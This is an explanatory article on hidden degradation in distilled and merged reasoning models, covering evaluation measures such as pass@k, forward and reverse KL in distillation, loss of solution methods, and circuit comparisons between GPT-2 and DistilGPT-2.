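# Hidden degradation in distilled and merged reasoning models

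## What distillation and merging do, and what it means for outputs to match

Distillation and merging both make a new language model from existing ones. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. In merging, a developer combines several models' weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) into a single set, most simply by averaging them. Both methods are common and cost far less than training a comparable model from scratch.

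Hidden degradation is a loss in a distilled or merged model that does not show up in the usual measure, the share of correct final answers on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers). A student or merged model may score as well as its sources and still reason less accurately, recover less well from its own errors, or fail on kinds of problems that the benchmark does not contain. Whether a model has degraded in this sense depends on what counts as a match, and two models can match in several ways that are easy to confuse.

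### How a reasoning model answers a question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its trace or chain of thought, before its final answer. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines the output of such a model as a sequence of steps followed by an answer, and adds that words like "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the points where the trace changes direction.

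DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, became the pattern for many open models of this type. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model averaged 8,793 tokens of trace per problem on a set of 2024 mathematics competition problems and solved 61.8% of them. It wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, which does not write long traces, averaged 711 tokens on the same set and solved 24.7%.

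Because the program draws tokens at random, a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Researchers therefore sample many attempts, and they summarise them in different ways. The first measure, pass@1, is the average share of attempts that are correct:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k) / k

where pᵢ is 1 if the i-th of k attempts is correct and 0 if it is not, with a further average over all the questions. The measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, takes the commonest final answer among the samples and scores only that one. On AIME 2024, an American competition for high-school students, DeepSeek-R1 had a pass@1 of 79.8%, a majority-vote score of 86.7% and a pass@64 of 90.0%, the last two with 64 samples per question.

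These measures can change independently. If a model answers a question correctly in 30% of its attempts, that question adds 0.3 to the sum used to calculate pass@1. Under pass@64 it almost certainly counts as solved, since the chance of 64 failures in a row is 0.7⁶⁴. Under majority voting it probably counts as solved if the wrong attempts are spread over many different answers, but probably counts as failed if 40% of the attempts agree on one wrong answer.

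### The forms of distillation

The classical form matches the teacher's token probabilities. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace it to work by Hinton and colleagues in 2015 and write the quantity that training reduces, at each point in a text, as

loss = − Σ q(a) log π(a)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, q(a) is the teacher's probability for that token and π(a) the student's. The loss is as small as it can be when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "but" 0.3. The student trains towards both figures, whereas a finished text would contain only the one word that happened to come next. The method requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, in this simple form, a vocabulary that both models share.

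The second form of distillation needs only the teacher's text. The developer collects the teacher's answers, including the traces, and applies supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model further to reproduce example texts. DeepSeek made its small reasoning models this way. Its researchers sampled several responses to each prompt from an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1, kept only the correct ones, and removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. About 200,000 more, on tasks such as writing and factual questions, came largely from the data and methods behind an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The full set had 804,745 samples, averaging 5,355 tokens each, and nearly half were mathematics.

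DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on this set, four from the Qwen family and two from the Llama family, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. It did not use reinforcement learning on them (training in which a model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for good ones). The student with 32 billion weights reached a pass@1 of 72.6% on AIME 2024. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning reached 47.0%, which helps explain why distillation became the standard way to make a small reasoning model.

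A student fine-tuned on a teacher's traces learns to predict each token after text the teacher wrote, but in use it must continue its own text. Once it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it is in a position its training examples did not cover. On-policy distillation, the third form, addresses this weakness by having the student write the attempt and using the teacher only to score it. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the American AI company Thinking Machines, compares the methods to ways of learning chess. Fine-tuning on traces is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice ends up in. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and hearing only who won. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the novice's moves.

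The grade for each token in the student's attempt is a penalty,

penalty = log π(token) − log q(token)

with π and q again the student's and the teacher's probabilities, given the text up to that point. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. If the two agree it is zero. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the commonest version computes this only for the token that the student actually drew, and leaves the rest of the vocabulary aside.

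In an example from Thinking Machines, a student asked to count ice cubes in a frying pan treated the question as arithmetic and missed that the ice would melt. The method heavily penalized the tokens that opened the misguided phrases. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because the teacher would have predicted the same answer after such a trace. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) states the general property that the signal at each position depends on the text up to that position and not on how the attempt ends. In its pure form, the method therefore brings a student's token choices closer to the teacher's without checking whether any answer is right.

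On-policy distillation can also take less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen3 developers in which a student that began at 55.0% on AIME 2024 reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. In a variant called self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student, and the teacher copy usually receives extra information, such as the solution.

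Developers distil mainly because they want small models. A small model costs less to run and is easier to update, and an organisation can keep it on its own machines when privacy requires that. DeepSeek also cited the energy demands of large models.

### Merging

Merging starts from specialists, models that developers have fine-tuned from one base model for different kinds of task, such as mathematics and programming. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the term task vector for the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of its base model. With K specialists and task vectors τ₁ to τ_K, the simplest merge is

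merged weights = base weights + c × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_K) / K

The number c sets how much of the average change is added to the base. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.70 in the mathematics specialist and 0.40 in the programming specialist. The task vectors at that weight are +0.20 and −0.10, and their average is +0.05. With c = 1 the merged weight is 0.55, the plain average of the two specialists. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) uses c = 1/K by default, which alone would give 0.525 here. It also shrinks the longer task vectors to the length of the shortest before averaging them. Ilharco and colleagues added task vectors instead of averaging them and chose the multiplier by testing on held-out data. Adding instead of averaging changes only the scale of c, since the sum is K times the average. Shrinking the longer vectors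 changes more than the scale, because it reduces the influence of the specialists that moved furthest from the base.

Merging is attractive because it takes no training and, if the developer fixes c in advance, no data. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) notes that a merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of the models it combines, whereas in an ensemble several models each process the question and a program pools their predictions. Early results were good. When Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors from image classifiers, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialists, and the best model made from all eight of their specialists kept 91.2%. Lee and colleagues describe merging as now common practice, including in the training of production models.

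### Five levels at which two models can match

A developer who reports that a distilled or merged model "matches" its source could mean any of the following:

1. Overall accuracy: both models answer the same share of questions correctly.
2. The answer to each question: both give the same final answer, right or wrong, on every question.
3. The probability of every token: after the same text, both give each possible next token the same probability.
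4. The written trace: both write the same steps on the way to the answer.
5. The internal computation: both arrive at their outputs by the same operations inside the network.

Two models with equal accuracy can still differ on many of the questions they get right. If each answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, they may have as few as 40 correct answers in common. In that case, one model is right and the other wrong on the remaining 60 questions, each of which is called a flip. Whether two models have equal accuracy also depends on the scoring. DeepSeek's students with 7 and 32 billion weights both score 83.3% on AIME 2024 by majority vote over 64 samples, but their pass@1 scores are 55.5% and 72.6%.

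A match at one level of the list does not always imply a match at the level before it. If two models agree on the probability of every token after every possible text, they also produce the same traces and answers equally often over many samples, because both are generated by drawing tokens from those probabilities. Agreement between two written traces is much weaker evidence that the models match. Suppose one model gives the next token a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.51. A program that always takes the most likely token will choose the same one for both models, and the traces may agree from beginning to end. Under random sampling, the second model departs from that trace at this point about half the time.

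Internal computation is the hardest level at which to establish a match, because different methods can produce the same answers. Suppose one pupil has memorised every product up to 12 × 12 and another knows long multiplication. On a test of those 144 products, they give the same answers and so have the same accuracy. Asking for their working might not distinguish them either, because the first pupil could have memorised that too. But on 13 × 17, the second pupil can add 13 × 7 = 91 and 13 × 10 = 130 to get 221, while the first can only guess.

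Studies of distilled and merged models differ in what they hold equal. Some match models on overall accuracy, and a few match them on individual answers. Others ensure only that the training data are correct, as DeepSeek did when it discarded wrong responses. In this last type of study, a loss may be visible in the student's own scores, in which case it is ordinary rather than hidden degradation.

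### Where a hidden loss can be

If two models have the same output distribution on every input, nobody who only uses them could have grounds for calling one the worse reasoner, however different they are internally. A hidden degradation must therefore lie in inputs that nobody tested, in parts of the output that nobody scored, or in what happens when a developer trains or merges the model again.

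A language model's input at each step is all the text so far, so its untested inputs include partly written traces that contain an error, as well as new questions. A benchmark starts from the question alone and reaches only the partial traces that the model itself tends to write. To learn how the model would continue from someone else's mistake, researchers have to insert one. The trace is also the largest part of the output that goes unscored, so an automatic check of the final answer accepts a solution in which two errors cancel out.

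Later training and merging need separate consideration because they act on the weights, and different weights can produce identical behaviour. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of x. The first unit outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, the second does the same for −x, and the network adds the two outputs. Swapping the units leaves the function unchanged but changes the incoming weights from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1. Averaging the two versions makes both weights 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x. In their survey of merging, Song and Zheng put the number of such reorderings at (n!)^L for a network with L hidden layers of n units each. Specialist models from the same base model mostly avoid this problem because fine-tuning tends to leave each unit in its original role.

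They can still differ in ways that appear only after merging. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compares language specialists after 256 and 2,048 steps of fine-tuning. With the longer training, their average accuracy on their own tasks rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, but the accuracy of the models merged from them fell by at least 2.4 points under every merging method tested. The specialists were not equally accurate in this comparison, and a developer who chose the ones with the higher benchmark scores would have ended up with a less accurate merged model.

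## Why a student does not become a copy of its teacher

The classical distillation loss is lowest when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher. If training reached that minimum on every input, the student would be a copy of the teacher, with no degradation hidden by its scores. Training usually doesn't reach it. Fidelity measures how closely a student's predictions agree with its teacher's. It differs from accuracy because a student can be right where its teacher is wrong.

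### Students that could match their teacher and did not

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) studied fidelity in image classifiers, before reasoning models existed. Their main measure was top-1 agreement, the share of test images for which teacher and student pick the same class as most probable. This measure needs a baseline because accurate models often agree even when neither learned from the other. For example, a model with 75% accuracy and one with 95% must agree on at least 70% of the images. The researchers therefore also trained a control student on a different teacher and checked how often it agreed with the original teacher. The control often agreed nearly as much as the student trained to imitate the original teacher.

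Distillation did produce a near-copy in their easiest experiment. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small network trained on only 200 images of handwritten digits. A student with the same architecture, trained on enough additional images labelled by the teacher, agreed with it on over 99% of the test set.

The result changed with ResNet-56, a larger network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The student again had the teacher's architecture, so it could have matched the teacher exactly with the same weights. Adding synthetic images to the distillation data raised the student's agreement with the teacher on the test set, but agreement stayed below 80%. With little added data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if the two disagree on some images. The student's accuracy fell as agreement rose. When the teacher was an ensemble of three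 networks, which was more accurate than a single student, agreement and accuracy rose together.

More varied training images only slightly improved the student's agreement with its teacher, which suggests that the main problem was not a lack of suitable inputs. With a five-network teacher, the best recipe for varying the images reached 86% agreement, against 84.5% for simple cropping and flipping. Stanton and colleagues also found that the student failed to match the teacher even on the distillation data, where it was trained on the teacher's output for every image. A ResNet-56 student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 95% of these images when they included 50,000 synthetic ones, and on about 60% under the heaviest image distortions.

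The difficulty appears to lie in optimisation, the search for good weights. In a simplified test with ResNet-20, the student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. The researchers then started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the student settled on a different and worse solution. At 37.5%, it reached nearly 100% agreement. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its own training was no better than starting from random ones. Weights that copy the teacher therefore exist, but ordinary training does not find them unless it starts close to the teacher's final weights.

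The percentages come from small image networks, but Stanton and colleagues also saw low agreement between student and teacher on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and in classifying film reviews. Among students of ensembles, the one that agreed most with its teacher was always the best calibrated, meaning that its probabilities came closest to how often it was right, though it was not always the most accurate.

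### Why later studies disagree about fidelity

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, studied this question in language models by distilling Qwen and Llama students with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and testing them on 19 tasks. Compared with plain fine-tuning, distillation raised the average mathematics score by 10.4% for the smallest Qwen student and by 0.2% for the largest.

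They then computed rank correlations, which are +1 when two quantities put the students in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite and near 0 when they are unrelated. On six mathematics benchmarks, the correlations between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher's final answers ranged from −0.63 to −0.09, and only two were statistically significant. The researchers compared the written steps of student and teacher using BLEU, a score for how many word sequences two texts share. The correlations between this score and performance ranged from −0.25 to 0.01, and none was significant.

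The result for written steps is weaker evidence than it looks. BLEU compares wording, so it gives a low score to a student that makes the same deductions in other words and a high score to one that copies the teacher's wording but changes a number. Ramesh and colleagues found that BLEU agreed closely with a measure based on sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's content), but neither measure tests whether a deduction is valid. They also trained the models with a maximum length of 256 tokens, so the study covers short worked solutions and not the traces of thousands of tokens that reasoning models write.

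In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of training data and found a strong positive link between a student's fidelity, or agreement with its teacher, and its performance. For each teacher, they trained two identical students on the same fraction of the teacher's dataset, one on the teacher's probabilities and the other on the correct labels. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, the label-trained student reached 35.4% accuracy and the distilled student scored 25.5 points higher. With the whole dataset, the label-trained student reached 74.4% and the distilled student's lead shrank to 2.1 points. Across datasets and data fractions, the distilled students that gained most in agreement over their label-trained counterparts also gained most in accuracy, but no distilled student agreed completely with its teacher.

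Much of the conflict follows from the limit that accuracy places on agreement. Two classifiers disagree wherever one is right and the other wrong, so their agreement cannot exceed 100% minus the gap between their accuracies. A teacher with about 74% accuracy and a student with 35% can agree on at most about 61% of images, and a student that agrees with this teacher more often must be more accurate. When the student has only a tenth of the data, the teacher's outputs carry information from the rest, and getting closer to the teacher mostly means getting more answers right. When teacher and student have the same data, the accuracy gap is small and additional agreement can consist of copied mistakes. Ramesh and colleagues' language models had been pretrained on large amounts of text and could already solve many of the problems without a teacher, so they are probably closer to the second case.

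Lanzillotta and colleagues found that distillation made a student's internal features more like its teacher's in image classifiers, but often not in language models. A language model student may therefore come close to its teacher's answers using different internal circuits.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Low agreement does not say what kind of thing the student lost. One candidate is a mode, which is one of several distinct kinds of output to which a model gives high probability, such as one way of solving a problem. Whether a student keeps all its teacher's modes depends partly on how training measures the distance between the two models. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. With q for the teacher's probabilities and π for the student's,

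forward KL = Σ q(a) log [q(a) / π(a)]

reverse KL = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / q(a)]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs a, which may be single tokens or whole solutions. Both are zero when the models agree on every probability and positive otherwise.

Forward KL weights each output by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises a student that gives almost no probability to something the teacher often produces. Reverse KL uses the student's probability as the weight instead, and the heavy penalty falls on outputs that the student often produces but the teacher almost never would.

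The classical distillation loss equals forward KL plus a constant that depends only on the teacher. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's traces also reduces forward KL, using the teacher's samples in place of its full probabilities. The usual penalty in on-policy distillation is reverse KL when averaged over the student's own tokens.

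### A teacher with two methods

Suppose a problem takes three steps and can be solved by two methods, A and B. The teacher uses A half the time and B the other half. It never mixes them within a solution, because a step from one method makes no sense after a step from the other.

Consider first a student that chooses each step independently. It has learned correctly that the teacher uses A half the time at every step, so it gives each of the eight possible sequences, from AAA to BBB, a probability of 1/8. Only AAA and BBB are coherent, which makes 1/4 of its solutions coherent. Its forward KL is

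½ log (½ ÷ ⅛) + ½ log (½ ÷ ⅛) = log 4 ≈ 1.39

and no other student that chooses its steps independently can do better on this measure. Its reverse KL is infinite, since it writes sequences such as ABA to which the teacher gives no probability at all.

A student that always uses A writes only coherent solutions but has lost B. Its reverse KL is 1 × log (1 ÷ ½) = log 2, or about 0.69. Its forward KL is infinite, because the teacher uses B half the time and the student never does.

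| Student | Coherent solutions | Methods kept | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses each step independently | 1/4 | A and B, often mixed | log 4 | infinite |
| Always uses A | all | A | infinite | log 2 |
| Picks a method at random, then continues it | all | A and B | 0 | 0 |

*MAD-OPD* (2026) shows that when a teacher's modes do not overlap and the student keeps only one, reverse KL is lowest if the student keeps the most probable mode. The reverse KL is then minus the logarithm of that mode's probability. This result holds only for a student restricted to a single mode, since a student able to represent the whole mixture could reduce reverse KL to zero.

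A language model can avoid both failures because it chooses each token based on all the text so far, whereas the student that mixes methods cannot look back at its first step. If the first step comes from A, the teacher always takes the second step from A too, and the student can learn to do the same. It then behaves like the student in the last row of the table, with a KL divergence of zero in both directions.

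A student can still make imperfect use of its earlier steps. Suppose it picks a first step at random and at each later step slips into the other method 10% of the time. In a three-step problem, 0.9² or 81% of its solutions remain coherent. In a 50-step problem, only 0.9⁴⁹ or about 0.6% do, though a slip rate of 1% would raise this to 61%. A student may also be unable to tell which method it is following if the two begin with the same words. A real teacher's probabilities are never exactly zero, so the infinite values in the table become large finite ones, but the same behaviour is still penalised.

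A student can also lose a method that it has the capacity to keep, because training under reverse KL may be slow to restore it. A network computes its probabilities from one score per option, and training changes each score in proportion to the slope of the loss. Suppose the student gives B a probability of 0.001 at the first step, while the teacher gives it 0.5. The slope for B's score under forward KL is π(B) − q(B), which is −0.499. Under reverse KL it is π(B) × (log [π(B) / q(B)] − reverse KL), or about −0.007. Both raise B's score, but the slope under forward KL is about 70 times as large. The example fits Zucchet and Linderman's more general finding that the direction matters when the student cannot represent the teacher or starts far from it, and that the two directions give nearly the same updates when the student can match the teacher and is already close to it. *Diversity-Aware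 Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) adds that sufficient capacity and exact optimisation are rare in practice, especially when the teacher is much larger than the student.

### What the direction does in practice

*KDFP* (2026) describes the common expectation that forward KL gives varied but possibly nonsensical responses, while reverse KL gives accurate ones that may lack variety. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) reproduces the textbook example of fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Forward KL spreads the curve over both peaks, and reverse KL places it on one.

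Zucchet and Linderman tested this expectation by measuring entropy. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more options. They proved that when a student with a standard output layer reaches a minimum of forward KL,

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + remaining forward KL

on average over the training data. A student that cannot match its teacher therefore ends up more uncertain than the teacher. The same relation holds for the student above that chooses steps independently: its entropy over whole solutions is log 8, the teacher's is log 2, and the forward KL between them is log 4. Reverse KL has no such guarantee. In a small simulated model it usually pushed the student's entropy below the teacher's, but raised it when the teacher became too hard to imitate.

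The pattern was clearer in language models. The researchers distilled Qwen3 teachers into a student with 0.6 billion weights on mathematics problems, and varied the direction of KL separately from the source of the training text. With every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, with an effect two to three times smaller than that of KL direction. The lower variety associated with on-policy distillation therefore came from reverse KL, not from training on the student's own text. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) locates the problem at tokens where the teacher's probabilities are spread over several plausible continuations, where a second solution method would begin. Lower token entropy is only an indirect sign that a student has lost methods, because entropy also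 falls when the student merely stops varying its wording.

Forward KL is not always better than reverse KL. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), a DeepSeek student with 1.5 billion weights trained on its own text. The run with forward KL collapsed, while reverse KL gave the most stable training and the best results on AIME 2024. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports the opposite ranking for a 546-million-weight student, whose prediction error on ordinary text was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL (lower is better). Prediction error on existing text penalises a model for every continuation it fails to anticipate, much as forward KL does, whereas a competition problem needs only one correct solution, so a student can do well with a single reliable method.

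Self-distillation adds a further risk because the teacher is a copy of the student, so any variety the student loses also disappears from later teachers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows this loop in a task with 100 possible actions, where two separate groups of actions earned equal reward. The teacher saw a correct action sampled from the student. The student slightly favoured one group at the start, so that group supplied more of these examples. The teacher then reinforced it, and the other group disappeared. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model kept both groups. Zucchet and Linderman trained a language model by self-distillation on chemistry questions. Its entropy collapsed under reverse KL, and also when the teacher was updated at every step. A slowly changing teacher prevented the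 second kind of collapse.

### Whether distilled models find fewer solutions

Direct counts indicate that students fine-tuned on a strong teacher's traces can solve a problem in more ways than the base model can, although the results above might suggest the opposite. Reinforcement learning, however, narrows the range.

In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 attempts per problem from four kinds of model: a base model, a model trained from it by reinforcement learning (RL), a DeepSeek student, and a distilled student further trained by RL. They grouped attempts with similar text and counted each group as one solution path. The table gives the average numbers of distinct correct and incorrect paths per problem. The AIME and AMC rows are for models with 1.5 billion weights, and the rows for the programming benchmark HumanEval are for models with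 7 billion.

| Test | Base | RL | Distilled | Distilled, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, correct | 4.4 | 3.3 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| AIME 2024, incorrect | 88.2 | 46.1 | 82.2 | 22.6 |
| AIME 2025, correct | 4.4 | 2.3 | 14.4 | 7.0 |
| AIME 2025, incorrect | 97.1 | 41.1 | 67.2 | 16.5 |
| AMC 2023, correct | 15.1 | 8.0 | 26.4 | 16.8 |
| AMC 2023, incorrect | 52.3 | 21.0 | 36.1 | 7.6 |
| HumanEval, correct | 23.6 | 5.8 | 48.9 | 26.6 |
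| HumanEval, incorrect | 54.4 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 3.5 |

Distillation increased the number of correct paths on every test. RL reduced the number of incorrect paths everywhere, and usually the number of correct ones too. The distilled models kept most of their incorrect paths in mathematics, though not in programming.

Some of the increase may come from how the paths were counted. A model that is right more often has more chances to produce a new correct path, and two long traces can use the same method but differ in wording. Higher accuracy cannot explain the fall under RL, because RL normally raises accuracy too. Matsutani and colleagues also did not match the training data of the models they compared. They did check whether the increase depended on DeepSeek's practice of giving the student several solutions to each problem, and found the same pattern after fine-tuning on a set with one solution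 per problem.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, compared 7-billion-weight models on six mathematics benchmarks. Two of the models had similar pass@1 scores, 0.510 for a model trained by RL and 0.526 for a distilled DeepSeek student. At pass@64, the student scored 0.795 and the RL model 0.760, barely above the base model's 0.754, even though the base model's pass@1 was only 0.379. The entropy of the first calculation in a trace, a rough measure of how many ways a model begins, was 1.24 for the student, 1.06 for the base model and 0.74 for the RL model. These differences may not be due to the training methods alone, because the student started from a mathematics-specialised Qwen model and the base and RL models did not.

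One school-level problem shows what the lower entropy meant. Henry plans to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than planned, drops 5 and has 110 left. To find last year's number, a solver can work backwards (110 + 5 = 115, 115 − 15 = 100, 100 ÷ 2 = 50) or set up the equation 2x + 15 − 5 = 110. The base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. The RL model used the equation in 53 of its 64 attempts and never worked backwards. Every model that Zhou and Li tested solved the problem at least once, so pass@64 on this question did not reveal the loss.

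Zhou and Li ran controlled experiments on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. A program can list every valid solution, so they could measure exactly what share a model finds, called its coverage. In one RL run, pass@1 rose from 0.051 to 0.285 while coverage in 320 attempts fell from 0.337 to 0.111. Even on the 58 problems the model solved both early and late in the run, coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286. The model no longer started the missing solutions, but it could often finish them when given the beginning. Supplying just the first number and operation of a chosen kind of solution raised the model's rate of completing that kind from 0.018 to 0.212. Blending some of the model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint also restored part of the coverage.

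A model fine-tuned from the same starting model as a second RL run had a coverage of 0.709 and a pass@1 of 0.333, while the RL model had a coverage of 0.268 and a pass@1 of 0.429. The demonstrations came from the solver program, which has every method available, not from a language model teacher. Coverage rose from 0.471 with one demonstrated solution per puzzle to 0.766 with eight.

A real teacher supplies a narrower selection. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) tested 16 traces per question from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Their Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items in a collection, was 10.95, compared with 13.81 for a set written to cover several approaches to each question. After the same RL stage, the student trained on the QwQ-32B traces had the lower pass@64, and its attempts were wordier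 and more repetitive. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) also reports that students perform better on new problems after RL when developers choose correct traces that differ in their steps.

Neither Matsutani and colleagues nor Zhou and Li counted the teacher's own solution paths. Their distilled students found more solutions than the base models in the comparison, but the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, might have found even more. A student could gain methods its base model lacked but fail to learn some of its teacher's. Measuring that gap would require sampling the teacher as many times as the student on the same problems.

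## Different internal computation behind similar answers

Even when a student gives the same answers as its teacher, it may compute them differently. To compare the computations, researchers have to examine each network's parts. GPT-2 and nearly all later language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's information separately. A circuit is a set of these components that together carry out one task.

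### How researchers test for a circuit

The main test is ablation, which disables a component by replacing its output with an average over other inputs, so that it passes on nothing specific to the current question. Researchers then measure how far the model's preference for the right answer falls. In a related test, activation patching, they run the model on a scrambled question but insert one component's output from the original question. If the preference for the right answer returns, that component carried the necessary information.

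Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, applied these tests to GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million weights, and its student DistilGPT-2, which has 6 layers and 82 million. The task was to continue a count hidden among other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". Their measure was the logit difference,

logit difference = log (probability of the correct number ÷ probability of the last number given)

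GPT-2 scored 6.12, meaning it gave the correct number about 450 times the probability of the wrong one. DistilGPT-2 scored 3.75, a ratio of about 43.

The researchers counted a component as part of the circuit if disabling it cut the logit difference by at least 20%. When they disabled everything outside the circuit, GPT-2 lost 19% of its logit difference and DistilGPT-2 lost 20%. When they disabled the circuit instead, the logit difference fell to about −0.3 in both models, so each gave the wrong number a slightly higher logit than the correct one.

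### What DistilGPT-2 kept from GPT-2

DistilGPT-2 kept three of the four main attention heads in GPT-2's circuit and had no counterpart for the fourth, which mainly records the previous number in the sequence. A single MLP in DistilGPT-2's layer 4 also appears to replace the two MLPs, in layers 9 and 10, that GPT-2 uses to compute the next number. The table shows how much of its own logit difference each model lost when the researchers disabled one head.

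| What the head does | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Records the previous number | −28% | no such head |
| Detects the numbers in the text | −33% | −88% |
| Carries them to the end of the text | −42% | −73% |
| Computes the next number | −35% | −78% |

The student depended far more on each head than GPT-2 did, which still had a logit difference of at least 3.5 after losing any one of these heads. Even so, removing any one head did not make the student prefer the wrong number on average. An 88% drop from 3.75 leaves a logit difference of about 0.46, so the correct number is still about 1.6 times as likely as the wrong one.

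Haskins and Adams repeated the test on two more pairs, disabling every component in turn. The average loss per component was 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in its student. It was 6.3% in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and 16.9% in DistilBERT. It was 0.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2% in Minitron, a student with about 4 billion weights.

Part of this gap follows from the students' size. Each of the three students has half as many layers as its teacher and the same number of heads per layer, so it has half as many components. If the same total effect is spread over half as many components, the average effect doubles. The measured ratios were higher, between 2.6 and 4, but the margins of error are wide enough to include a ratio of 2. The study didn't compare the students with a small model trained without a teacher, so the results don't show whether distillation or small size caused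 the greater reliance on single components.

The Llama pair is the most relevant to hidden degradation because the student, Minitron, did slightly better than its teacher on the counting task, with a logit difference of 4.87 compared with 4.18. Yet disabling a single component lowered the student's score by at least 20% in eight cases, and the teacher's in only two. Minitron's developers made it by removing half of the teacher's layers and then training the rest on the teacher's token probabilities.

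Haskins and Adams also propose an alignment score to help developers choose between students of similar accuracy. It pairs each teacher component with the most similar student component and averages

similarity × (1 − difference in influence)

over all pairs, where influence is the effect of disabling a component, scaled so that the most important one in each model scores 1. The score can be high when the student fails. In a version of the counting task with number words, GPT-2 had a logit difference of 3.81 and DistilGPT-2 one of −1.64, but their alignment was 0.94 out of a possible 1. A likely reason is that most components have almost no influence in either model, and every such pair counts as agreement.

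### One circuit that failed and one that survived

*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) studied two other circuits in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. The first completes texts such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", for which the right answer is "Anna". GPT-2 chose the right name in 94.8% of cases and DistilGPT-2 in 35.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. DistilGPT-2 may favour the name that appears twice, though the researchers did not test this.

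In GPT-2, a series of heads finds the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other name to the end. No component of the student contributed comparably to the right answer, and the largest contribution from any student layer was about 160 times smaller than the largest in GPT-2. The attention patterns of some student heads correlated with those of GPT-2's name-copying heads, at up to 0.78, but none of these student heads favoured the correct name. Similar attention patterns are therefore weak evidence of a shared function. Haskins and Adams had found loose, weaker counterparts of several of the GPT-2 heads used for this task in the student, and it failed the task in their tests too.

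The second circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. GPT-2 gave valid endings a total probability of 0.855, and DistilGPT-2 gave them 0.750. The largest contribution came from layer 9 in GPT-2 and from layer 4 in DistilGPT-2. Head 1 in DistilGPT-2's layer 4 had nearly the same attention pattern as head 1 in GPT-2's layer 9, with an average correlation of 0.945.

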